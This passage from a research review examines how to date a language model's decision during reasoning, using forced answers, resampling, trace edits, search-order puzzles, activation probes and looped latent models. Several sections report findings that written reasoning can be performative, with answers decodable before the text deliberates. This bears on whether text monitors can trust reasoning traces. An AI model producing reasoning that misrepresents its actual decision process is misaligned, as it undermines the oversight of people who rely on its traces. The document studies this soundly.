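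In a study of search, forcing an answer shows the model's provisional choice, while resampling predicts its final one. Suppose a satisficer with a reservation level of 10 always reads the five options from the top. If a researcher cuts its trace after it has evaluated A, the forced answer should be A, the best option so far, but every free continuation should end in B. Bogdan and colleagues treat a model as having converged once more than 98 percent of continuations give the same answer. By that standard, this satisficer has converged on B before it evaluates any option.

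Resampling is more useful for estimating when a model stops. If 70 of 100 continuations from the point where the model has just evaluated B go on to another option, the estimated probability of stopping at B is 30 percent. Repeating this with options of different values would show whether the probability jumps once the value reaches some level, as satisficing predicts, or rises gradually, as Reutskaja and colleagues found for people choosing snacks. Caplin and colleagues had to estimate the same probability by pooling many people's decisions.

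### Changing the text

Forced answers show when the model's choice changed, but not whether the reasoning text caused the change. Researchers can test this by editing the text. Lanham and colleagues had a second model insert a mistake into one sentence, let the original model continue from there, and checked whether its final answer changed. Averaged over the positions of the mistake, the answer changed on about half of the algebra problems but only 7 percent of the easiest science questions.

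Dalton ran a similar test with solutions that the model itself had gotten wrong. In ten of the additions, one version of the model had reached a wrong final answer in its written solution, although both versions could solve the problem without reasoning. When given the full solution, the version that had written it repeated the wrong answer all ten times, and the other version did so seven times.

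Okcu and colleagues replaced the reasoning for one decision's grid with part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. In 396 such pairs, the forced answer was usually the move from the decision that supplied the reasoning. That move received an average probability of between 0.60 and 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move the model had originally made in the grid. This held even when they used only the first tenth of the other decision's reasoning.

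Adding a single sentence to the reasoning often changed the model's provisional answer. Okcu and colleagues cut the reasoning off at various points and added a remark that the model should double-check and that its second-ranked move was correct. When the move it would eventually make had a probability below 0.7, the forced answer switched to the suggested move every time. When that probability was at least 0.95, it still switched 62.5 percent of the time. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the answer in only 9.6 percent of cases.

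Editing the model's internal activations had much less effect. The researchers edited activations over roughly the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where they could read fairly well how decided the model was. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6 percent of the time, the same as adding a random pattern of equal size. Replacing all of one layer's activations in this window with those from another decision produced that decision's move at most 20.8 percent of the time. Okcu and colleagues caution that the information in the activations may still matter, because they tried only some locations and kinds of edit.

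These experiments are good evidence that the forced answer depends on the written reasoning. They also suggest that the answer depends too readily on whatever is stated there, since the added sentence contained no evidence about the grid. If a trace reads "B would do" and the forced answer is B, the model may have weighed the options and preferred B, or it may just be repeating the last conclusion in the trace.

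### What the five-option trace shows

The six-line trace coded earlier can be compared with an answer trajectory. In that trace the model evaluates A (6), B (11) and C (9), then chooses B. Suppose a researcher cuts the trace after the evaluation of A, the evaluation of B and the comparison with C, and the forced answers are A, B and B.

By Caplin and Dean's conditions, the model counts as an ordinary satisficer. Its provisional answer changes only once, from A, worth 6, to B, worth 11, which fits sequential search. The model moved on from A, so its reservation level must be above 6, and it ended with B without examining every option, so the level must be at most 11. The coded text, however, had ruled out every fixed reservation level, because the model went on to evaluate C.

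The two records are consistent. The trajectory contains no sign that the model examined C because C never became the forced answer. Together, the records indicate that the model held B while it evaluated C, and then kept it. If the lines about C were part of the search, the model was not satisficing with a fixed level. Alternatively, it stopped at B, as a satisficer would, and the lines about C are performative.

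To separate these possibilities, the researcher could change C's value to 13 in both the prompt and the trace, delete the comparison with B, and take the forced answer again. If the answer stays at B even though C is now better, the evaluation of C probably had no effect on the choice. A move to C would be weaker evidence that the choice was still open to revision, because the grid experiment shows that one sentence can easily move a forced answer. The researcher could also resample from the end of line 3. If most continuations evaluate C, the extra evaluation is typical of the model rather than an accident of one trace.

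If the researcher also cuts before the first line, and the forced answer is B there and at every later cut, the answers are no longer evidence that A was below the reservation level. Any level up to 11 would fit, because the model might have considered B first while reading the prompt. A maximizer that had miscalculated D before writing anything would also fit. The order A, B, C in the text would no longer be good evidence of the order of search.

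A single early answer of B is weak evidence that the model chose before writing, since a model that picks at random would name B one time in five, and another might favour the second item in any list. The researcher would need to test many menus with different values. If the forced answer before any text matches the final choice far more often than such habits can explain, the model is choosing before it writes. The provisional answers might also run B, A, B, B, moving to A while the text discusses A. If these answers are treated as preferences, the switches form a cycle and violate sequential search, although Dalton's additions suggest that the unfinished text may have caused the switch to A.

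### Testing a reservation rule on models

No published study appears to have applied Caplin and Dean's conditions to the answer trajectories of language models. The closest work examines the actions of shopping agents rather than their provisional answers. *CAVEAT* (2026) reviewed 200 runs in which agents had to find and buy a product. In failed runs, the agent often compared only a few visible options before settling on a product that met the essential requirements. This looks like satisficing, but an agent that always stopped after two or three products would behave the same way. Agents in successful runs searched more widely, but agents in both groups often wrote that they had searched enough, so these statements did not distinguish a narrow search from a wide one.

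A proper test could reuse the sums from the human experiment, with a default option worth nothing. The researcher would cut each trace several times during the evaluation of each option and check that every switch was to a more valuable option. Whenever a model ended with an option it had abandoned in another menu, the coded text should show that it had evaluated every option. The text would also show whether the model kept evaluating options after its forced answer had settled.

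Brief flips between answers would be the main difficulty. Qwen3-4B's raw trajectories averaged about two flips each on multiple-choice questions, and each flip away from an option and back counts as a violation of sequential search. Smoothing the trajectories would remove most of these violations, but it would also make almost any model look more consistent. Caplin and colleagues compared their subjects with simulated people who switched at random. A study of models would need a similar comparison, with the same smoothing applied to the simulated trajectories.

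## Changing the search order to see whether the answer follows

An agent that takes the first acceptable option it finds should give a different answer when its search order changes. Researchers can test this from the answers alone, without having to trust the reasoning trace. Qinhan Hou and Jing Tang did so in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, using puzzles with several correct answers.

### Default solutions

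In Hou and Tang's main task, five entities each take a different one of five values, and a list of facts such as "E1 is not in V2" leaves exactly two, four or six valid solutions. They told the models that any valid solution was acceptable and collected 32 responses to each of 72 problems. They used three open models throughout (Qwen3-1.7B, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b) and the larger gpt-oss-120b in some experiments. They also adapted 48 logic puzzles written in ordinary language, removing clues until each had two to four solutions.

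Each model tended to give one solution, its default, far more often than the others. On problems with six solutions, the default made up 58 to 72 percent of valid answers. If the models had chosen at random, the most common of the six would have made up about 26 percent. Any two of the three main models had the same default on 63 to 81 percent of problems, compared with about 30 percent if one of them had chosen at random.

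A model might give the same solution repeatedly because it cannot find the others. To check, Hou and Tang added facts that left only one solution, such as "E1 is in V3", and counted how often the model gave that solution. Average success on the main task was between 95 and 100 percent, even for solutions that the models gave only 4 to 10 percent of the time when choosing freely. On the ordinary-language puzzles it ranged from 77 to 100 percent. The models are therefore unlikely to leave out the rare solutions because they cannot find them. However, the added facts also make a puzzle easier, so the models may never have considered those solutions in the original version.

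### Two search orders for one puzzle

Hou and Tang suspected that the default was the first solution an ordered search would reach. A depth-first search fills in one entity at a time, trying the possible values in the order the puzzle states them. When no value fits, it backs up and changes an earlier choice. It stops at the first complete solution.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara must give talks at 1, 2 and 3 o'clock, one at each time, and Cara can't speak at 3. Four schedules work. A search in name order puts Ann at 1 and Ben at 2, and finds that only 3 is left for Cara. It backs up, moves Ben to 3 and puts Cara at 2.

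One rule is to start with the person who has the fewest possible times. Here that is Cara, who has two while the others have three. The search then puts Cara at 1, Ann at 2 and Ben at 3 without reaching a dead end. Programs that solve such puzzles have long used this rule.

| Order of people | Times tried as 1, 2, 3 | Times tried as 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Name order | Ann 1, Ben 3, Cara 2 | Ann 3, Ben 2, Cara 1 |
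| Fewest candidates first | Ann 2, Ben 3, Cara 1 | Ann 3, Ben 1, Cara 2 |

Each combination leads to a different schedule first. So if a model uses one of these four searches and reports the first schedule it finds, its answer shows which search it used.

### Predictions made before the answers

Hou and Tang compared eight search procedures on earlier data and found that the "fewest candidates first" procedure did best. They then drew 48 new problems, presented each in four ways, and recorded each procedure's predictions before collecting any answers.

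The informative cases are those where the fewest-candidates rule and name order predict different solutions. In those cases, the fewest-candidates rule matched 48 percent of Qwen3-1.7B's responses, 48 percent of Olmo's and 42 percent of gpt-oss-20b's, while name order matched 11, 12 and 16 percent. In gpt-oss-120b, the fewest-candidates rule led by 40 percentage points. Across all presentations, it predicted the main models' most common answer 63 to 69 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for a random guess.

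These problems can't show that the models count candidates, because the entity with the fewest candidates always appears in the most facts, just as Cara is the only speaker with a restriction. A model might start with her only because she stands out in the prompt.

In a second experiment, Hou and Tang replaced value labels such as V1 and V2 with arbitrary words, so that the models could not rely on a familiar order, and stated the words in one order or its reverse. Reversing the words raised the share of responses that gave the newly predicted solution by 38 to 42 points. Reversing the order in which the prompt listed each entity's excluded values had an effect of only 4 to 7 points. An ordered search would produce this difference, because it tries values in their stated order but has to check every restriction wherever it appears. A general preference for items listed first explains the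 difference less easily.

Hou and Tang also told the models which order to use. They chose orders that lead to a different first solution from those predicted by name order and by fewest candidates first. The share of responses giving the intended solution rose by 38 to 83 percentage points when they specified the order of entities, by 13 to 31 when they specified the order of values, and by 39 to 72 when they specified both. On the ordinary-language puzzles, it rose by 27 to 54 points.

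These results show that models can largely follow a search order, but they are weaker evidence of how models search when they aren't told how. The instructions also told the models to keep the first choice that led to a complete solution, so a model that complied would stop there whatever it would normally do. Reversing the values is more informative because it leaves the request unchanged.

### Whether the traces show the same search

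When Hou and Tang made the models answer these puzzles immediately, without written reasoning, the share of valid answers fell by 57 to 86 percentage points. The fewest-candidates rule also lost much of its lead over name order in the three models where they could measure it. This suggests that the search happens largely through the text, although the test also supplied the opening of the answer and left the models little room to write.

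Hou and Tang then took 24 traces from each main model, cut each trace at nine evenly spaced points, and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. They measured commitment by the share of continuations that ended in the original trace's solution, not by forced answers. For the median trace, that share reached 90 percent between 40 and 80 percent of the way through, depending on the model and the number of solutions.

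Commitment also jumped when the model first guessed a value instead of deducing it, as in "Suppose E4 = V2". From the last cut before this guess to the first cut after it, commitment rose by 44 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 18 for Olmo and 11 for gpt-oss-20b (with an uncertainty range of 1 to 22). In the puzzle about talks, "Suppose Cara speaks at 1" would leave two of the four schedules, so a trace that records a real search should show a jump like this. If the model had already settled on a solution before writing, the guess would have changed little. But the cuts are a tenth of a trace apart, so other text in that stretch may account for some of the rise, and commitment tends to grow between cuts anyway.

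The traces can also be used to check the search order inferred from the answers. The first trial matched the one predicted by the best-fitting search procedure in 18 of 23 Olmo traces, 10 of 24 gpt-oss-20b traces and 13 of 24 Qwen3-1.7B traces. The match is good for Olmo, but most gpt-oss-20b traces began with a different trial, even though the model's answers often fitted the rule. A different first trial may still lead to the predicted solution, for instance if it hits a dead end and the model backs up. Hou and Tang do not report how often a random trial would match, so the two lower figures are hard to judge.

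Trace length is weaker evidence still. If the text records the search, a puzzle with more dead ends should produce a longer trace. Each additional dead end in the predicted search was associated with about 2 percent more text for Olmo and gpt-oss-20b, but Qwen3-1.7B showed no clear link. Dead ends in a name-order search did not predict length in any model, but the two counts predicted length almost equally accurately. Hou and Tang also compared versions of the same puzzle that differed only in their labels, and found a clear link between dead ends and length in only one of six comparisons.

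### People and models on the same puzzles

The method also works for closed models, whose traces researchers can't read. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave 104 people 100 puzzles, each with three to eight solutions. They also collected 100 answers to every puzzle from each of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They measured how widely the correct answers spread with normalized entropy:

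$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log_2 p_j$$

Here $k$ is the number of solutions and $p_j$ is the share of correct answers that give solution $j$. The measure is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if the answers are spread evenly. It averaged 0.82 for people, 0.48 for Claude, 0.45 for Gemini and 0.29 for GPT. The gap was widest on small Sudoku boards, where the task was to find any legal cell for a given digit. People scored 0.91 there, while GPT scored 0.02 and so almost always chose the same cell.

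Each person answered a puzzle once, so the human figure reflects differences between people, while each model figure reflects repeated answers by one model. A group of people who each had their own fixed search order could also score 0.82, so this comparison does not show that an individual person searches less predictably than a model.

In a separate experiment with 417 people, Wang and colleagues reflected ten Sudoku and Minesweeper boards from left to right, from top to bottom, or both. They mapped the answers back to the original cells and measured how much the distribution of answers had changed, from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). The average was 0.21 for people and between 0.68 and 0.92 for the models. For GPT, the change rounded to 1.00 when the boards were flipped upside down, so it almost never chose the same underlying cell. A solver that scans from the top and reports the first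 legal cell would behave this way.

People often search from the top too, as about half the subjects in the experiment with sums did, but reflecting the boards had little effect on people here. The effect was statistically significant in 6 of 30 comparisons for people and in 28 of 30 for each model. On such small boards, people may start in many different places.

Highlighting cells had a similar effect. The researchers outlined some correct cells and an equal number of incorrect ones in gold. The models gave a highlighted solution almost every time, whereas people's answers shifted less than half as much towards the highlighted solutions. The outlines may have changed which cells the models considered first, or the models may have treated them as hints.

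None of this shows when a model would stop searching on its own, because the models were prompted to give "the first correct answer that comes to mind".

### The equal-value objection

A model that reports the first solution it finds looks like a satisficer. In these puzzles, though, every valid solution is equally good, so a maximizer would stop at the first one too. The earlier equation for the reservation level makes this precise. Give each valid solution a value of 1 and each invalid one a value of 0. Once a searcher holds a valid solution, the improvement it can expect from another look is

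$$\int_{1}^{\infty} (u-1)\,f(u)\,du = 0,$$

which is less than any positive cost of looking. Stopping is therefore optimal.

Rubinstein and Salant show that the overlap is general. Their satisficer makes the same choices as a maximizer who distinguishes only between satisfactory and unsatisfactory options and breaks ties by position in the list. *Sorting and filtering as effective rational choice procedures* (2018) similarly shows that if the satisfactory options are exactly the best ones, a satisficer picks the same option as someone who sorts the list by preference and takes the top one. The experiments on search order are therefore evidence about the order of search but not about the standard for stopping.

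Even the claim that the models stop early assumes that they don't find all four schedules for the talks and then report the one they found first. Hou and Tang's attempts to make the answers more varied offer some evidence for this assumption. Asking the models to choose uniformly at random among the valid solutions barely changed how widely their answers spread, but presenting the puzzle in a random order each time spread them much more widely. On problems with six solutions, random ordering took Qwen3-1.7B from using the equivalent of about 2.5 solutions to about 4.6.

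Language models are poor at choosing randomly, which could also explain why the instruction failed. But when Hou and Tang told the models to list every solution before choosing one at random, the answers of Olmo and gpt-oss-20b became more varied. These two models can apparently vary their choice after writing out the alternatives, which suggests that they don't usually have all of them available when they answer. The evidence is mixed, since Qwen3-1.7B's answers became less varied and Olmo gave far fewer valid answers.

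If the prompt asked for every solution, stopping at the first one would also be a failure, whether or not the solutions are equally good. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* that models perform poorly on tasks that require a comprehensive set of answers. A model that gives an incomplete list may have stopped too soon, or it may have looked for more solutions and failed to find them.

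The search rule also leaves many answers unexplained. Hou and Tang fitted a statistical model in which each valid answer comes either from one of their eight search procedures or from a random choice among the solutions. Random choice accounted for 28 percent of the probability for Olmo, 47 percent for Qwen3-1.7B and 48 percent for gpt-oss-20b. Some of these answers may come from a search that makes occasional errors. On problems with six solutions, when a model did not give the first solution predicted by the fewest-candidates rule, it gave the second 29 to 40 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. But a single search procedure with random errors fitted new data better than the mixture for only one model, Qwen3-1.7B.

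The ordinary-language puzzles are weaker evidence of which procedure the models follow, because three plausible procedures reach the same solution on 41 of the 48. Hou and Tang therefore present the rule as a description of the models' outputs, not of the computation inside them.

### Options of different value

If some solutions are better than others, a maximizer must keep searching after the first valid one unless it knows that nothing better remains. The simulated shops in *CAVEAT* come close to this situation, because each task has one best product and many others that meet the requirements. In one experiment, the researchers moved an inferior product to a sponsored position near the top of the results and changed nothing else. Agents bought it in 48 of 60 runs, compared with none of 60 before the move. The move would not have changed the choice of an agent that compared every product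 accurately.

A fixed reservation level doesn't explain the result well either. Before the move, agents had opened the product's page in 45 of the 60 runs and bought something else each time. If they had rejected it as below their standard, they should have bought it after the move only if they found nothing better in the whole shop. The sponsored label may also have changed how they judged the product, so the test did not isolate the effect of search order.

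A larger version of the shop had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. When the shop was neutral, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 90 percent of runs. When the shop used sponsored placement, misleading discounts and other ways of steering buyers, the model stopped on the first page in all 50 runs and bought a product that met the requirements but was not the best. An agent that sorts the whole catalogue by price can find the cheapest product at the top of the first page, so stopping there does not by itself show that the search was narrow. Here the inferior purchases show that the model stopped too soon, but a rule of stopping after a fixed number of products would again explain this as well as a rule of stopping once a product meets a standard.

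Graded values could separate these explanations in the puzzle about talks. Suppose each schedule attracts a different number of people, the number takes some work to calculate, and the model has to find the schedule with the largest audience. A fewest-candidates search that continues past the first valid schedule might find schedules with audiences of 60, 80, 100 and 90, in that order. If the researcher reverses the times, the search finds them in the opposite order.

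| Agent | Audience chosen, times 1, 2, 3 | Audience chosen, times 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the first valid schedule | 60 | 90 |
| Satisficer with a reservation level of 75 | 80 | 90 |
| Looks at two schedules and takes the better | 80 | 100 |
| Maximizer | 100 | 100 |

Reversing the order would also identify the miscalculating maximizer, because it would choose the same schedule both times if its mistake stayed the same. The researcher could then estimate a satisficer's reservation level by gradually raising the audience for the first schedule until the model stops there. Since the models in Hou and Tang's study followed the predicted order only about half the time, the test would need many answers to each version of the puzzle. Ideally, it would also use coded traces to confirm which schedules the model had evaluated.

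## Reading the model's internal state to date its decision

If a model's answer follows the search order, a researcher can tell which option it probably reached first, but not when it settled on that option. Forced answers give a time, but the model may make its choice only when told to answer. A probe predicts the answer from the activations that the network computed while writing the trace, without prompting the model to answer.

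### Training a probe

At every token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, usually thousands long. To train a probe, a researcher collects many traces, records the numbers from one layer at a chosen point in each, and labels each trace with the answer the model eventually gave. The researcher then fits a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the numbers, and tests it on new questions.

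Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used one of the simplest kinds of probe. Their models answered yes-or-no questions, and they recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning. Let $\mu_{\text{yes}}$ be the average activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes", and $\mu_{\text{no}}$ the average for the others. The probe is the difference between them, and the score of a new question with activations $x$ is the cosine of the angle between $x$ and that difference:

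$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}, \qquad s = \frac{x \cdot w}{\|x\|\,\|w\|}$$

Suppose the activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 1) for "no". Then $w$ is (2, 0). A question with activations (4, 1) scores 0.97 and one with (1, 3) scores 0.32, so the first is more likely to end in "yes". Cox and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. The AUC is 0.5 for a probe that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. For a choice among five options, a probe would produce five scores.

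### What a successful readout establishes

A probe that works on new questions shows that the answer is decodable, meaning that the activations contain information that predicts it. The questions must be new because a large probe can memorise its training data. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained four probes of increasing size to predict the answer to a puzzle before the model had written anything. Accuracy on the training questions rose with probe size from 30 to 96 percent, but accuracy on new questions stayed near chance.

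Information that a probe can decode may play no part in the model's choice. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites work in which probes recovered the correct answer while the model was generating a wrong one. A researcher who treated such a probe's output as the model's decision would date a decision the model never made. Researchers studying choice should therefore train probes to predict the model's own answer, whether or not it is correct.

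To test whether the information affects the answer, researchers edit the activations and see whether the answer changes. A change shows that the edited pattern can affect the answer, but not that the model normally relies on it. The edit may have changed the answer in another way, such as by making the word "yes" more likely when the model answers.

A correct prediction of a choice also doesn't show that the model has already made it. Before a satisficer has examined any of the five options from earlier, resampling can reveal that it will end with B, and a probe might do the same if the activations contain enough information about the options. The early readout of B would then be correct even though the search hadn't started.

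### Answers readable before the reasoning begins

Cox and colleagues tested five small models that were trained to follow instructions but not specially trained in long reasoning. The questions asked whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

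| Task (Gemma 2 9B) | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC of probe | Answers changed when reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% |
| Social acceptability | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% |
| Sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% |

The probe was least able to predict the answer in advance for logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. It predicted the answer well for the sport questions, yet when the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the model changed its answer to about half of the 50 questions they tried. So an answer that can be predicted in advance can still depend on the text that follows. When Cox and colleagues substituted misleading reasoning on the anachronism questions, between 52 and 78 percent of answers changed, depending on the model. These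 results suggest that the early answer is provisional.

Adding a multiple of the probe's direction $w$ to the activations at every token the model wrote flipped answers more often than adding equally large random vectors at right angles to $w$. Strong random vectors also flipped about half the answers, as you would expect if the model were reduced to guessing. When pushed towards "yes" on a question about Lionel Messi, one model wrote that Messi is a basketball player and answered accordingly. In other cases the written reasoning stayed correct but the conclusion contradicted it.

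Cox and colleagues take those contradictions as a sign that the answer can bypass the written reasoning. However, they also added $w$ at the tokens where the model stated its answer, so the edit may have acted directly on those words. They acknowledge this and leave open whether the edit changed a commitment the model had already made. In GPT-OSS-20B, the one reasoning model they tried, answers were harder to predict in advance on every task except anachronisms, and adding $w$ had almost no effect even on that task.

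### Comparing the activations with the text

Boppana and colleagues tracked the probe's predictions through the whole trace in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and compared them with forced answers and with the predictions of a language model that read the text. A probe that used a single token's activations did little better than chance, so they used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and combines the tokens' activations. They trained it on traces cut at random lengths so that it could make a prediction at any point.

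The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall across 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers predicted the model's eventual answer well from the start, long before the reader could find a commitment to an answer in the text. On the science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together.

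Their performativity rate puts a number on this contrast. Let $\Delta_{\text{probe}}$ be the rate at which the probe's accuracy rises as the trace goes on, and $\Delta_{\text{monitor}}$ the rate for the model that reads the text. The performativity rate is

$$|\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}}|$$

The rate is the average difference in slope between the probe's and the reader's smoothed accuracy curves, measured over each 5 percent of the trace. If the probe's accuracy rises from 85 to 95 percent over the trace while the reader's rises from 10 to 90, the average slopes are 0.1 and 0.8, so the rate is 0.7.

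| Comparison | Recall questions | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe against text | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answer against text | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, probe against text | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, forced answer against text | 0.334 | 0.185 |

The rate compares slopes, so it misses a constant gap between the probe and the text. If the probe were always 30 points ahead, the two slopes would match and the rate would be zero. The rate should therefore be read alongside the gap itself, which was also much larger on the recall questions.

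One of DeepSeek-R1's traces shows how this could mislead a study of search. The question was what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B more than 90 percent before the reasoning began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. A coder working from the text alone would have recorded three complete searches, even though the probe's confidence did not change during them.

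Smaller models seem to decide later. Boppana and colleagues repeated the comparison on smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance on the same recall questions and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. Small models may need to reason through questions that larger models can answer from memory.

### Backtracking and hedging

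Boppana and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek-R1 writes "wait" and changes direction less often when its answer is already settled. If it were only performing deliberation, it might do so just as often as when undecided. On recall questions, they separated the 215 of 522 traces in which the probe's confidence started at 90 percent or more and never fell below that level. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations appeared about 2 times per 100 paragraphs in these traces and 4.5 times in the rest.

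In one of the less confident traces, the model had to give the output of a line of Python code. It first leaned towards the answer that is correct in Python 2. It then noticed that the question specified Python 3, and the text and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time, as they should in a real change of mind.

Such passages are a fairly weak sign of real uncertainty, since the confident traces contained nearly half as many. A learned habit of writing "wait" on questions that look difficult could also produce part of the difference. The passages also don't show when the model's internal state changed. On the recall questions, DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations tended to follow jumps in the probe's prediction, while GPT-OSS-120B's tended to come before them, and the pattern depended on the window size the researchers used.

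Scalena and colleagues found a lot of hedging after the answer had settled. They defined the commitment boundary as the sentence that most raises the model's confidence when it is forced to answer. To test whether later text mattered, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. When they changed 20 percent of the numbers before the boundary and cut off the rest of the trace, the answer stayed the same in only 61 percent of cases. When they changed 20 percent of the numbers after the boundary and kept the full trace, it stayed the same in 95 percent. Changing half of the later numbers altered the answer 28 percent of the time, so they go too far in calling the later steps "epiphenomenal", meaning that they have no effect on the answer.

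These findings are compatible. A trace with many reconsiderations is more likely to come from a model that was undecided at some point, but any particular reconsideration may come after the decision. For example, a model that writes "let me check C again" may have been undecided between B and C earlier but already settled on B by the time it writes this.

Boppana and colleagues emphasise question difficulty in explaining when a model settles on an answer, while Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more. A Gemma model reached its boundary after 13 to 23 percent of its text, compared with 43 to 68 percent for gpt-oss-20b. But Scalena and colleagues discarded every trace for questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning. This excluded many of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the most performative text, which may explain part of the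 disagreement.

Scalena and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish three states: no confident guess yet, a guess that the model will later abandon, and the final answer. This is close to what a study of search needs, because the middle state is a provisional choice. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, the probe detected the final answer within two sentences of the boundary in 92 percent of traces, but at the exact sentence in only 27 percent. That would be too coarse for the six-line trace coded earlier, in which the model evaluates A, B and C and picks B, because an error of one sentence could change whether the model appears to have settled on B before or after "C comes to 9".

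### The option about to be named

Han and colleagues raise a more serious objection to using probes to date decisions. Just before a model writes an option's name, its activations must contain whatever is needed to produce that name. A probe might detect this signal rather than a decision.

To distinguish the option the model would name next from its final answer, researchers trained a separate probe to predict each from the same activations. They used a synthetic puzzle in which the model has to work through rules to find the right candidate. They took measurements at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, in traces where it had not yet named the right one, so the next option named and the final answer always differed.

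For the small model Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next mention was right 96.6 percent of the time and the probe for the final answer only 22.1 percent. Guessing would have given 23.4 and 18.6 percent. (The first figure is higher because the right candidate was never the next one named.) Han and colleagues subtract the chance level from each accuracy and take the difference:

$$(0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) \approx 0.70$$

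The difference was 0.58 for a Llama model. It also wasn't confined to the last layer, whose job is to produce the next word.

In these puzzles, the model had probably not worked out the answer yet, so the second probe may have had no answer to detect. A probe can read an option almost perfectly even when the model has made no decision. The final answer became readable only just before the model wrote it in its conclusion, with accuracy rising from 18 percent sixteen tokens before to 39 percent four tokens before and 86 percent one token before. A probe trained on those last tokens may learn to recognise an option that is about to appear.

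The probe might also have been too weak to detect an answer that was there. To test this, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the final answer to the activations. With the signal at a tenth of its full strength, the probe's accuracy rose from 22.1 to 31.7 percent. The probe was therefore sensitive to that kind of signal, though the model may encode a real decision differently.

#### A case where the final answer dominates

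Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, on multiple-choice questions. This time they used an attention probe over the whole trace so far, as Boppana and colleagues had, again only at points where the next option mentioned was not the final answer. The probe for the final answer was 63 percentage points more accurate than guessing the most common letter, while the probe for the next option mentioned was 23 points more accurate.

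The probe for the final answer was 40 points better than the guess even before the trace had mentioned any option letter, so the early readout was not a copy of the text. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80 percent of the time and the correct one 12 percent. This supports Boppana and colleagues' claim that some answers are readable early, but it doesn't show that the model had committed to them.

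The final answer is also an easier target, since it stays the same throughout a trace while the next mention changes. The model, task, points examined and probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, so the reason for the reversal is unknown. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors, but the probes for the next mention did not train reliably on the puzzles. They point out that this failure is not evidence that the information is missing.

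#### Interventions that settled little

Han and colleagues edited the model's activations to test whether either signal affects its choice. They first checked the method at the point where the model states its answer, where the answer should have been easiest to change. Pushing the activations in the direction that the probe associated with a different candidate changed the answer in none of 400 cases, so they drew no conclusion.

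In an exploratory test, researchers replaced the activations just before a mention of one candidate with those from just before a mention of another. The model then named the second candidate 70 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when the replacement came from a random point in the trace. But its final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of cases, about the same as with no edit. The effect on the named candidate is unsurprising, because those activations have to produce the next word. The lack of a clear effect on the final answer may mean that the order in which a trace mentions candidates can change without affecting the choice, though the researchers had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as no effect.

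#### Applying the objection to the five options

If a probe run over the six-line trace predicts C just before "C comes to 9", C may have become the provisional favourite, or the model may only be about to write "C". If the probe predicts B at that point, the next mention cannot explain the result, which strengthens the case that the model had already settled on B. Researchers should therefore train a second probe to predict which option is mentioned next, and give most weight to points where the two predictions differ.

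Another precaution is to read the activations well before any answer appears. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a preliminary study of Qwen3-8B, takes readings at the start of the response and a quarter, half and three quarters of the way to the stated commitment. The objection applies less to these readings than to one taken immediately before the answer, unless another mention is close by.

### Search that leaves no text

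Probes matter most if a model can search without writing. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a model built to do this. Huginn is a looped model, which passes its activations through the same four layers again and again before it produces a word. If $h_i$ is the internal state after pass $i$, then

$$h_i = R(h_{i-1}), \qquad p_i = \text{softmax}(C(h_i))$$

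where $R$ is the repeated block, $C$ is the part that turns a state into a prediction, and $p_i$ gives the probability of each possible next token. The model's training varied the number of passes, so $C$ can read the state after any of them. Researchers get an answer trajectory without training a probe or interrupting any text.

Cui and Ye gave the model 260 questions with four options each and ran 30 passes per question. Typically, the four options began with roughly even probabilities, then one moved ahead, and the model either stayed with it or switched. When asked what starfish are classified as, the model first favoured "fish" and later moved to "echinoderm". The probabilities took 54 percent more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were unrelated to the question. When no option was correct, the probabilities stayed spread out to the end.

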